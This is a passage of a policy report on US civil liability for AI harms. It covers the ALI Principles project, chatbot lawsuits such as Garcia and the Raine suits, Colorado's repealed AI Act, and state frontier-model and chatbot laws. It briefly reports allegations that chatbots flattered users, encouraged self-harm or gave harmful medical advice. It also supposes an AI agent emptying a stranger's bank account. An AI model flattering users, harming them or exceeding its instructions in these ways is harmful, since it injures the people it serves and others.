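The American Law Institute is now drafting *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project its Council approved in October 2024. The stated aim is to find principles in existing tort law for assigning responsibility when AI systems cause harm. Law professors Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale are writing the document. Their advisers include a serving justice of the Colorado Supreme Court, federal appeals judges, lawyers who represent injured people, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

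The American Law Institute's project on AI liability covers bodily injury and property damage, and leaves defamation, privacy and copyright to other projects. It will produce "Principles" rather than a restatement because there is not yet enough case law to restate, as Geistfeld explains in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Principles are usually written for legislatures and agencies as well as courts, and they carry less weight with judges because they are not meant to describe settled law. The history of section 402A suggests that this disadvantage may matter less than it seems.

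A final text is some way off. The American Law Institute scheduled a meeting for 30 October 2026 for advisers and interested members to discuss a Preliminary Draft, the earliest formal stage. The Council and then the membership must approve later drafts. Members voted on no AI drafts in May 2026, according to the Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026). At that meeting, they approved the sixth tentative draft of a restatement on choice of law that the Institute began in 2014. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), a law firm's summary of an interview with Geistfeld, expects courts to confront the issues long before a finished volume appears, though preliminary drafts are already part of legal and academic discussion.

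Geistfeld describes the task as working out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require." The answer depends heavily on which existing law is adapted. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule for companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath products like ChatGPT. An article on The ALI Adviser argues that the usual case for strict liability leaves out how much the cost of compensating people through insurance would rise if liability were wider. Many scholars favour strict liability because they think AI systems are too opaque for victims to prove carelessness, so the company should pay regardless and insure itself.

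Another article there proposes reviving part of section 402A. The Restatement (Third) of 1998 defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design. That definition works for a cracked bottle, since the other bottles have no crack, but it works badly for a chatbot because every user gets the same model and no blueprint specifies its answers. A plaintiff would have to attack the design itself, and the Third Restatement generally requires proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Under section 402A, courts also considered what an ordinary consumer would expect, as California courts still can, and a family like the Raines could argue much more easily that a chatbot fell short of those expectations.

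A restatement can align courts without legislation because any state's top court can adopt a section when a case raises the question. The American Law Institute gives the example of a Utah babysitter who lost the sight in one eye when a four-year-old threw a rubber toy at her. In her case, the Utah Supreme Court adopted a section of the Third Restatement in March 2016 under which children younger than five cannot be negligent.

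Courts can also decline to adopt a rule, or find that a statute prevents it. Bexis (2010), the pen name of a lawyer who defends product makers, surveyed which states had accepted the Third Restatement's product liability rules. An Arizona appeals court had followed the Restatement's approach to design defects. In Arkansas, a statute already made consumer expectations the test, and the state's Supreme Court had never considered the design rule, although it had followed another section of the Restatement. Courts resisted the Second Restatement much less, probably because few legislatures had written product liability statutes by 1965. Legislatures are already active on AI, so courts will consider the Institute's Principles in conditions more like those of 1998, when the Third Restatement's product rules were published.

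### From *Garcia* to the suits against OpenAI

The first prominent chatbot ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought against Google and the maker of Character.AI over her 14-year-old son, who had used the app. On 21 May 2025 Judge Conway dismissed one claim and let the rest proceed, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *AI Chatbot Lawsuit Clears Key Legal Hurdle in Landmark Case* (2025). The surviving claims included those that seek to hold Google responsible for its alleged part in developing the app.

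Judge Conway distinguished between the app and the ideas expressed in it, and so let the product claims proceed only to the extent that they concerned the app's failure to confirm users' ages or to let users exclude indecent content, according to Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. She drew on a 2022 ruling in which a Florida trial court made the same distinction about the app that Lyft uses to direct its drivers. A court thus applied a rule about ride-hailing to chatbots in under three years, although neither ruling binds any other court. The distinction helps plaintiffs who can point to a missing feature. It fits the Raines' case less easily because the design features they challenge, such as ChatGPT's memory of past chats and its tendency to flatter, did their alleged harm through words.

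The company also argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Judge Conway agreed that it could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", as Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reports. AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*, from a firm that represents plaintiffs, says she rejected the argument entirely, which overstates the ruling because she left the question open. Critics thought even that ruling went too far. AEI, a free-market think tank, warned that developers would hold back if other courts followed her, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes the free-speech group's brief supporting the company's request for an immediate appeal.

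State law determines whether an app is a product, so fifty top courts could give different answers and persuade one another only slowly. But one US Supreme Court decision would settle in every state whether the app's output is speech, because that is a federal constitutional question. OpenAI's November 2026 argument that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's conversations therefore has much larger stakes than its argument that ChatGPT is a service.

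No higher court reviewed *Garcia*, because the parties announced a settlement on confidential terms on 7 January 2026, before trial. Later judges can cite the order, but only as one trial judge's preliminary view. Canon and Baum wrote that courts depend on litigants to bring cases, and courts also depend on litigants to continue them. A company that expects an unfavourable precedent can pay to avoid it, and the families have strong reasons to accept. This probably slows the spread of rules that favour plaintiffs.

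Settling one case at a time is harder for OpenAI because it faces many more cases. The 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco were still pending without a verdict in early December 2026, and plaintiffs keep filing new ones. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce her anti-seizure medication. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the plaintiff alleges that the chatbot's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

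All of these plaintiffs sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, although they come from several states and countries. In the 1960s, by contrast, a Pennsylvania court ruled on a keg that exploded in Pennsylvania. If injured people from everywhere sue in San Francisco, $p$ rises in California and falls elsewhere, and other states' top courts may go years without a chance to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Few courts would then have ruled differently from California's, but other states would be slow to adopt its rule formally. Families who sue at home could cite California's opinion, and choice-of-law rules may require California judges to apply other places' law to some claims.

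Even if courts agreed that a chatbot is a product, plaintiffs would still have to prove that it caused their harm. According to Ballard Spahr, Geistfeld compares AI cases to litigation over drugs and toxic chemicals, where plaintiffs often have to prove causation with probabilities. Such proof relies on expert witnesses, and states have never agreed on whether to follow *Daubert*, the federal standard for admitting expert testimony. Two states could therefore adopt identical liability rules and still differ on whether a jury may hear a psychiatrist who links a chatbot to a suicide. In *Negligence & AI* (2026), Och, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, expects negligence suits to produce increasing fragmentation as long as no federal standard exists.

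### Statutes that adjust the judges' rules

Several legislatures have begun to change tort law for AI without replacing it. California's AB 316, enacted in October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, applies when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried roughly this argument when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity. Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame other people. OpenAI can therefore continue to argue that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. Few courts would have accepted the barred argument anyway, so the law mainly helps plaintiffs by saving them the cost of fighting it.

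Utah acted before California. In 2024 it passed a law that stops a business accused of violating certain consumer protection statutes from defending itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. Utah's bar applies to enforcement of those statutes, while California's covers civil claims generally, including negligence. The wording also differs, so the two laws look more like separate responses to an obvious excuse than like one state copying another.

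Laws that deny legal personhood to AI show much clearer signs of copying. Idaho's 2022 statute withholds personhood from "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". North Dakota's 2023 law excludes nearly the same four things from its definition of a person, in the same order. The two legislatures are unlikely to have written these lists independently. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes bodies of water, weather and astronomical objects. Judging by the lists, the sponsors seem to have worried at least as much about activists winning legal rights for rivers as about AI.

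Personhood bans change almost nothing for an injured person today, since no American court treats an AI system as a person who could be sued in its maker's place. Two similar bills in Missouri and Ohio in 2025 went further. Both declared AI systems non-sentient and made people such as owners and developers responsible for the harm those systems cause. Only the personhood bans, which cost companies nothing, have spread into statute. That fits emulation better than learning, because states can't learn from the results of banning something that has never happened.

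Strict-liability bills would change much more, and none has become law. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would make the developer of a covered AI model liable, however careful it had been, when the model injures someone other than the user through conduct that would be a tort or a crime if a competent adult had done it. The bill does not apply if the user intended or could have anticipated the conduct. Adam Raine's parents could not use it, because he was the user. The Tumbler Ridge families could not use it either if the developer successfully argued that the killer intended what she did. The bill better suits cases such as an AI agent emptying a stranger's bank account while carrying out an innocent instruction.

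New York legislators have also proposed strict liability for AI. The product liability bills in New York and Illinois that MultiState describes would settle by statute, without waiting for a lawsuit, the question that *Garcia* only partly answered. They would also cover harm to users, as section 402A did. A legislature that wanted to help families like the Raines would do more by copying these bills than by copying Rhode Island's approach, but as of early December 2026 no state had either kind of law in force.

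## Learning from the first adopters: Colorado's AI Act

A legislature doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit, so it can let another state try a rule first and copy it if it works. To learn this way, legislators need not only a published law but also a result they can observe, reason to think the law caused it, and reason to expect the same at home. For example, if injuries fall after a state regulates a chatbot, a neighbouring state would still have to rule out that the company changed the product everywhere that year, and check whether its own residents use it in the same way.

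States sometimes learn from each other's results. Shipan and Volden's 2008 study of cities measured only how many people already lived under antismoking laws, but *When the Smoke Clears* (2014) examined whether such laws worked. It covered state laws adopted between 1996 and 2007 that restricted young people's access to tobacco, and found that states were more likely to follow others that had succeeded in limiting youth smoking. The effect was stronger where the legislature was more professional and where local governments had already tried such restrictions. Shipan and Volden interpret both as signs of expertise, which helps officials recognise successful policies and use them.

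Youth smoking suits such a study unusually well because health agencies regularly survey teenagers about it, so a legislator can look up the rate before and after a law. But when a state cut smoking and others copied its law, they may have done so for another reason, such as respect for its health department.

### Colorado's act, from signature to repeal

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024, and other legislatures could have watched it in the same way. Colorado had no working law to learn from. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, one of the main sponsors, said a Connecticut bill had influenced his. The Connecticut bill failed that year, reportedly after the state's Democratic governor threatened a veto. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, traced Colorado's text to model legislation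 by a human resources technology company. Workday said it had talked to lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. If both accounts are right, a company's wording reached Colorado through another state's failed bill.

The act, SB 24-205, passed the House 41–22 and the Senate 28–7, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May 2024 with a letter of reservations. It dealt with algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how an AI system treats or affects people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability, in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. If an employer bought software to screen job applications, the vendor would be the "developer" and the employer the "deployer". From 1 February 2026,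 both would have to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

The act's supporters soon wanted to change it. In June 2024, the governor, the attorney general and the sponsors called for revisions in a joint letter, according to Simon's sympathetic history, *Colorado’s AI Act*. A bill to amend the act failed in the 2025 session, and Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor, blocked a delay with a filibuster. Polis then put the act on the agenda of a special session in August 2025. The state's budget director had forecast that the act would cost the state alone between $2.5 million and $5 million a year, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*.

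Rodriguez proposed a complete rewrite. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to shape it, according to an Axios Denver count that Simon cites. Negotiators reached a tentative deal on a Sunday night, but it collapsed by Monday, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Rodriguez's draft made them jointly and severally liable, so an injured person could collect the full amount from either company, even one with a small share of the fault. The draft also protected companies in some circumstances, but Rodriguez removed those protections on the Senate floor. He then withdrew the liability provision, too late to save the deal. Legislators changed only the act's start date, to 30 June 2026, and Polis signed the delay on 28 August, according to Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*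 (2025).

In March 2026 Polis released a framework for a narrower law. It dropped the bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and relied on notices to consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The National Law Review lists the lawsuit's grounds as free speech, interference with interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. One of xAI's arguments was that the act would force developers to change their models' output to suit the state's preferred viewpoints.

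The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April. It argued that the act breached the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups but let them discriminate to increase diversity. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* links the move to the federal AI Litigation Task Force.

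On the day the Justice Department stepped in, Weiser and xAI jointly asked the court to pause enforcement. Weiser told the court that he would not write rules until the legislative session ended or enforce the act until the rules were final, according to Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). The magistrate judge agreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April.

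Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189. Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law repealed the original act before it took effect and before any judge had ruled on whether it was constitutional. Other states that want to impose the same duty of care still don't know whether it would survive in court.

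The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the April order covers it too. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. Weiser cannot act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still on hold in October.

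Weiser's department held a hearing on draft rules on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations jointly asked for stronger rules.

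### The two acts compared

The table compares the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No such duty |
| Developer's information for deployers | Uses, training data, limits, and how the developer tested for and reduced bias | Uses, training data, limits, and instructions for monitoring and human review |
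| Deployer's internal checks | Risk-management programme, yearly impact assessment and yearly review, with exemptions for some small firms | Records that show compliance, kept for three years |
| Discovered discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Notice before a decision | Direct notice to the person where possible, with the system's purpose | Notice that the deployer uses the tool; a prominent posting or link is enough |
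| After an adverse decision | Reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, a chance to correct data, and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |
| Right to sue under the act | None | None |
| Discrimination suits under other laws | Unchanged | Developer and deployer share liability according to fault |

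The replacement's main change is to remove the duty to prevent discrimination. Under the 2024 act, an employer whose screening software rejected qualified older applicants could have broken the law by failing to look for the problem. Under the replacement, the employer complies if it gives the required notices, keeps records and offers the required review. EPIC also objects that many of the industries most likely to use such tools are exempt from the notice and review duties.

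The remedy changed much less. Only the attorney general could have enforced the 2024 act, which carried fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Rejected applicants could not have sued under it, and legislators expressly barred people from using a breach of it as the basis for a suit under any other law. An applicant who wants compensation has always had to sue under a different statute, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act.

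The replacement law sets out in more detail who pays in those suits. If a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 70% at fault and the software vendor 30%, the employer owes $70,000 and the vendor $30,000. The vendor is liable only to the extent that the employer used the software as the vendor intended or marketed it, and that the software's output materially influenced the decision. The law does not create joint and several liability, so unless existing law already provides it, the applicant loses the vendor's $30,000 if the vendor is bankrupt. It also voids contracts that would make one company pay for the other's own discrimination, so a large vendor cannot use its standard terms to shift its share onto a small employer.

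This is the only part of either act that is strictly a liability rule, and it settles the question that caused the 2025 deal to fail. Another state could adopt it without the notice duties. A researcher who coded Colorado as having "repealed its AI Act" would miss this rule.

### What other states did with the model

In April 2026, Bloomberg Government still described Colorado's 2024 act as the broadest state law on businesses' use of AI, although several other legislatures had tried something similar.

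Virginia came closest to adopting a law like Colorado's. In 2025 its legislature passed HB 2094, which placed similar duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March, arguing that it would burden businesses and discourage investment. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded him in January 2026, and Democrats controlled both chambers. The legislature then enacted a law to study the subject instead of passing the bill again.

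Connecticut, where Colorado's sponsor had found the model for his bill, failed to pass a broad bill in 2024 and 2025. Its legislators turned to a narrower one, SB 5, in 2026. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers giving the formal notice that federal law requires for large layoffs have had to disclose whether AI played a part in them. This duty gives workers information but does not make anyone liable for a biased decision.

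New York's S 1169 goes further than Colorado did by combining duties on high-risk systems with independent audits and a private right of action, which would let an injured person sue without relying on the attorney general. It had not become law by early December 2026. Texas narrowed a broad proposal into a 2025 statute that forbids developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate. Simon thinks violations are nearly impossible to prove, a reasonable concern because there is rarely evidence that anyone intended software to be biased.

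A handout from the New Mexico Legislature describes the Colorado act's duties and enforcement, notes that the act has no private right of action, and then covers critiques of it. The handout is direct evidence that officials elsewhere studied the act, but it doesn't show whether the critiques changed anyone's vote.

### Did other states learn from Colorado?

Other states could see the political and legal consequences of Colorado's 2024 act, but not whether it reduced discrimination, because no company ever had to obey it. Simon documents more than a year of public fighting, and the suit showed that a company would challenge such a law with the federal government's help. Gilardi and Wasserfallen count political consequences as results, so a legislator who dropped a similar bill after watching this would have learned from Colorado in their sense.

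The dates limit how much this can explain. Connecticut's bill had already failed when Polis signed Colorado's. Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill five months before the special session and more than a year before xAI sued. Virginia's 2026 regular session ended in March, so the suit probably did not influence the state's choice of a study either. Connecticut and New York were still in session when the suit began, but Connecticut's governor had opposed a broad law since 2024.

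The lesson people drew from the act also depended on when they assessed it. After the special session, Simon wrote that the act was remarkably hard to undo and that other states were watching it as a model, but legislators undid it the following May.

Lobbying probably explains more than learning between states does. The same kinds of company can make the same objections in every capitol, so bills could shrink in similar ways even if no legislator looked at another state's law. Industry was not united, though. Workday's head of public policy congratulated Polis on signing the act and hoped that other states would align with it. And in August 2025 the 150 lobbyists in Denver won only a delay, not the repeal that some of the rival bills offered.

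Federal pressure explains the timing of Colorado's replacement act better than its content. Polis had published his plan to drop the audits before xAI sued, and his reservations about the original act dated from the day he signed it. Some federal pressure did precede the March framework, since President Trump issued his executive order on state AI laws in December 2025. Legislators had long planned to revise the act before 30 June, and Titone told Bloomberg Government that waiting until the end of a session was normal for a subject this complex. The suit came after two years of objections to the act, though it may have made it easier for the act's defenders to accept a rewrite they would otherwise have resisted.

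A change of party cannot explain Colorado's reversal, since Democrats held the governorship and both chambers throughout. The 2024 House vote was largely partisan, while the 2026 replacement had sponsors from both parties, including Republican senators Cleave Simpson and Barbara Kirkmeyer. Party could explain Governor Youngkin's 2025 veto in Virginia but not what happened there next, because a new Democratic governor should have made the bill easier to pass. The Democratic governors of Colorado and Connecticut shared Youngkin's worry about the effect on the AI industry. Governors may feel responsible for a state's economy in a way that individual legislators do not, regardless of party.

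Most plausibly, similar objections, backed by similar companies, narrowed these bills separately in each state, and Colorado's troubles then gave opponents elsewhere a convenient example. Committee records in which legislators cite Colorado as their reason for changing a bill would be better evidence of learning than the order of events. Colorado's legislators were responding to their own state's experience, so their reversal is not diffusion.

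### Why liability rules give slow feedback

Colorado's replacement law may produce its first official results in January 2028, when the attorney general must start reporting on enforcement to the legislature. The report will cover the number of actions filed and completed, and how many companies received time to fix a violation and failed to do so. None of these figures measures how many people biased software turned away. The reporting requirement expires on 1 January 2030, so the law guarantees only two reports, in 2028 and 2029.

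The 2024 act would have produced better evidence. Companies that discovered discrimination would have had to tell the attorney general, and deployers would have had to assess their systems every year. But the assessments the attorney general collected would have been exempt from disclosure under the state's open-records law, so legislators in other states would have depended on whatever he chose to publish.

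Rules that work through private lawsuits are slower still. More than a year after the Raines sued, the San Francisco cases still had no verdict, and appeals can add years. When a company settles on confidential terms, as Character.AI and Google did with Megan Garcia, other states do not learn what the claim was worth or whether a jury would have accepted it. Legislators comparing two states with different liability rules may learn only that both have lawsuits.

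The best result of a liability rule is an injury that never happens, and nobody can count those directly. The alternative is to compare injury rates, which takes a long time when serious injuries are rare. Suppose two similar states each expect four serious chatbot injuries a year, and one passes a liability rule that cuts its number to two. Over $n$ years, the expected difference is $2n$ injuries, and the random variation in that difference has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{6n}$. For a test at the usual 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations:

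$$\frac{2n}{\sqrt{6n}} \ge 2.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 12 \text{ years}$$

That assumes that the rule halves injuries, that nothing else changes, and that both states count injuries equally well. But a new law tends to change how many injuries are reported. If employers have to tell rejected applicants that software influenced the decision, more applicants will complain, and discrimination may appear to rise even as it falls. Developers also replace their models every few months, so by the time a researcher had twelve years of data, the products that caused the early injuries would no longer be in use.

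Companies can estimate compliance costs before a law takes effect, trade associations can publicise them, and a developer can sue before anyone has to comply. Legislators watching the first adopters of liability rules will therefore see the costs years before any benefits. A state that waits for evidence may conclude that a rule failed when it has seen only the early costs.

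## Copying a template: frontier-model laws and chatbot laws

No other state has enacted a law as broad as Colorado's 2024 act, but two narrower kinds of AI law spread in 2025 and 2026. Frontier-model laws place safety duties on developers of the most capable general AI models, and three states have passed them in nearly the same form. Chatbot laws place duties on companies that offer conversational AI, often as a companion or to minors. Sixteen states had at least one chatbot law by the end of October 2026. These chatbot laws differ a good deal, especially in what an injured person can claim.

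### Three versions of one frontier law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The developer must publish a report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and it may not punish employees who report serious risks. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send summaries of its risk assessments to the state.

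New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) describes critical harm as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

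Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026, which follows New York's amended text and adds a yearly independent audit. The table draws on the *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, a list of state statutes from the law firm Orrick. The start date for the audits comes from *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an article by Engine, a group that represents startups.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
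|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | All developers above the computing threshold, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Only developers above both thresholds | Only developers above both thresholds |
| Safety framework and model reports | Yes (framework for large developers only) | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
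| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when danger is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Right of victims to sue | None | None | None |

The differences rarely create conflicting obligations for a company. If a large developer learned of a serious incident at noon on 1 March 2027, New York and Illinois would require a report by noon on 4 March, and California by 16 March. The developer could prepare one report for the earliest deadline and send it to all three states, though it would have to address it to four offices.

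New York and Illinois also left out smaller developers. The omission probably has limited practical effect, because Orrick describes the penalty in California's SB 53 as applying only to violations by large developers. A startup that trained a very large model would have duties in California but face no listed fine for ignoring them.

None of the three laws gives victims a right to sue. They also address much larger disasters than the ones now in court. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. By comparison, the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people. The laws could still help a plaintiff indirectly. If a company publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, a lawyer can offer the framework as evidence of what the company thought reasonable care required.

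Connecticut's SB 5 uses the same computing and revenue thresholds, but its frontier provisions copy only the protection for employees who raise concerns, with a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

### The chatbot laws

Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the 2026 sessions. Democrats had introduced 53% of them and Republicans 46%, so the subject had not split the parties as broader AI regulation has. The table below gives the five chatbot laws from 2025 listed in that review and the 13 laws from 2026 that cover companion or general-purpose chatbots, ordered by effective date. Most entries come from Orrick's tracker. The details of New York's second law come from LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* and Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), and those of Tennessee's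 law come from Engine.

| Law | In force | Chatbots covered | Main duties | Who may sue, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | 7 May 2025 | Mental health chatbots | Say that it is AI; limits on advertising and on selling health data | State: $2,500 per violation |
| Maine LD 1727 | 24 Sept 2025 | Bots in commerce that could pass for human | Say that it is not human | Under the state's unfair-practices law |
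| New York S 3008C | 5 Nov 2025 | AI companions | Crisis protocol; notice every 3 hours | State: up to $15,000 a day |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | 1 Jan 2026 | Open-ended AI chat services | No knowingly encouraging a child towards self-harm, sex, drugs or violence | Child or parent: actual damages, at least $1,000 per violation; also the state |
| California SB 243 | 1 Jan 2026 | Companion chatbots | Notice, crisis protocol, yearly report | Anyone injured: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
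| Iowa SF 2417 | 1 July 2026 | Public conversational AI | Notice, crisis protocol, safeguards for minors | Actual damages or up to $1,000 per violation, capped at $500,000; no private plaintiff named |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | 14 July 2026 | Companion chatbots | Notice, crisis protocol, safeguards for minors | Under the state's unfair-practices law |
| Colorado HB 1263 | 1 Jan 2027 | Public conversational AI | As Iowa, plus age estimation | Under the state's consumer protection law |
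| Connecticut SB 5 | 1 Jan 2027 | AI companions | Notice, protocol that also covers violence, safeguards for minors | Under the state's unfair-practices law |
| New York S 9051B | 1 Jan 2027 | Most chatbots | Age checks; 12 kinds of feature banned for minors | State: up to $25,000 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 Jan 2027 | AI companions | Notice, crisis protocol, safeguards for minors, yearly report | Individuals: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
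| Rhode Island S 2195 | 1 Jan 2027 | AI companions | Notice every 3 hours, protocol that also covers harm to others | Up to $15,000 a day; no private plaintiff named |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 Jan 2027 | Companion chatbots | Notice, crisis protocol, no manipulation of minors | State, and individuals under the Consumer Protection Act |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Companion chatbots | Age checks, risk assessments, independent audits | State: up to $15,000 per violation; children who suffer actual harm, for some breaches |
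| Georgia SB 540 | 1 July 2027 | Companion chatbots | Notice, crisis protocol, safeguards for minors | Up to $10,000 per violation; no private plaintiff named |
| Idaho S 1297 | 1 July 2027 | Public conversational AI | As Iowa | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, capped at $500,000; no private plaintiff named |
| Nebraska LB 525 | 1 July 2027 | Public conversational AI | As Iowa | At least $1,000 per violation, capped at $500,000; no private plaintiff named |
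| Tennessee SB 1493 | Enacted 2026 | AI trained for certain kinds of conversation | No knowingly training such a model | Prosecutors, for a felony; individuals: $150,000 |

The table leaves out laws that only restrict AI therapy or customer-service bots, a temporary California ban on toys with companion chatbots, and a New York rule that social platforms must switch off AI companions for minors by default. Published counts disagree because of choices like these. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted 11 states in June and expected Hawaii to be the twelfth. The table here has sixteen because it also includes Maine, New Hampshire, Tennessee and Utah, whose laws are narrower or unusual. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives a count of twelve states that enacted laws in the first half of 2026 but lists only eleven, including California and New York,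 which passed their first such laws in 2025.

Excluding Tennessee's, only seven of these laws were in force in early December 2026. When Oregon's governor signed SB 1546 in March, California's SB 243 had been in effect for less than three months. Legislators who borrowed from California that spring were probably emulating it, because its law was too new to have shown results.

### Who first let victims sue

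California's chatbot law, SB 243, already gave injured people a private right of action when Oregon's legislature acted. *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), from the law firm Cooley, names California as the first state to create this right, while the lobbying group Engine incorrectly names Oregon.

New Hampshire has a better claim than California to being the first state to let families sue chatbot operators. It enacted HB 143, which makes an operator directly liable to a child or parent, in the summer of 2025, before Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October. But under HB 143 a family has to show that the operator knowingly directed a communication to the child, intending to encourage something like self-harm. Few companies intend that, so California's law was the first that a typical family could use to sue.

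Some lists, including JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* and Gluck and Fryc's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), mistakenly name New York among the states whose chatbot bills allow private suits. *Common Chatbot Provisions* mostly describes proposals as of February 2026, including the original S 9051. Xinhua's report on the version that Hochul signed in October mentions only penalties that the attorney general may seek, so the private right to sue seems to have been removed before she signed the bill.

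Washington belongs on the lists of states whose chatbot laws let people sue, but those lists tend to leave out a limit. HB 2225 makes a violation an unfair practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets people sue over injury to their "business or property". Washington's Supreme Court has held that this excludes losses from personal injury. A user could sue if a chatbot tricked them into buying it gifts, but the parents of a teenager who died probably could not recover for the death under this law.

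Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in ten conversations with a 15-year-old, who then harms herself, and her family pays $40,000 in hospital bills. In California or Oregon she could claim the $40,000, since it is more than the $10,000 she would get at $1,000 per violation. In Washington the family would probably get nothing under the statute. In New York the state could fine the company, but the family would have to sue for negligence or product liability. In Tennessee, if the law covered the company's conduct at all, the claim would be $150,000.

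Advocacy groups disagree about how much Tennessee's law covers, and courts will have to settle the question. Engine says the law makes it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, which would cover nearly every chatbot. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, says the law forbids training a chatbot to be manipulative. Each group has an interest in its own reading.

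### Several templates instead of one

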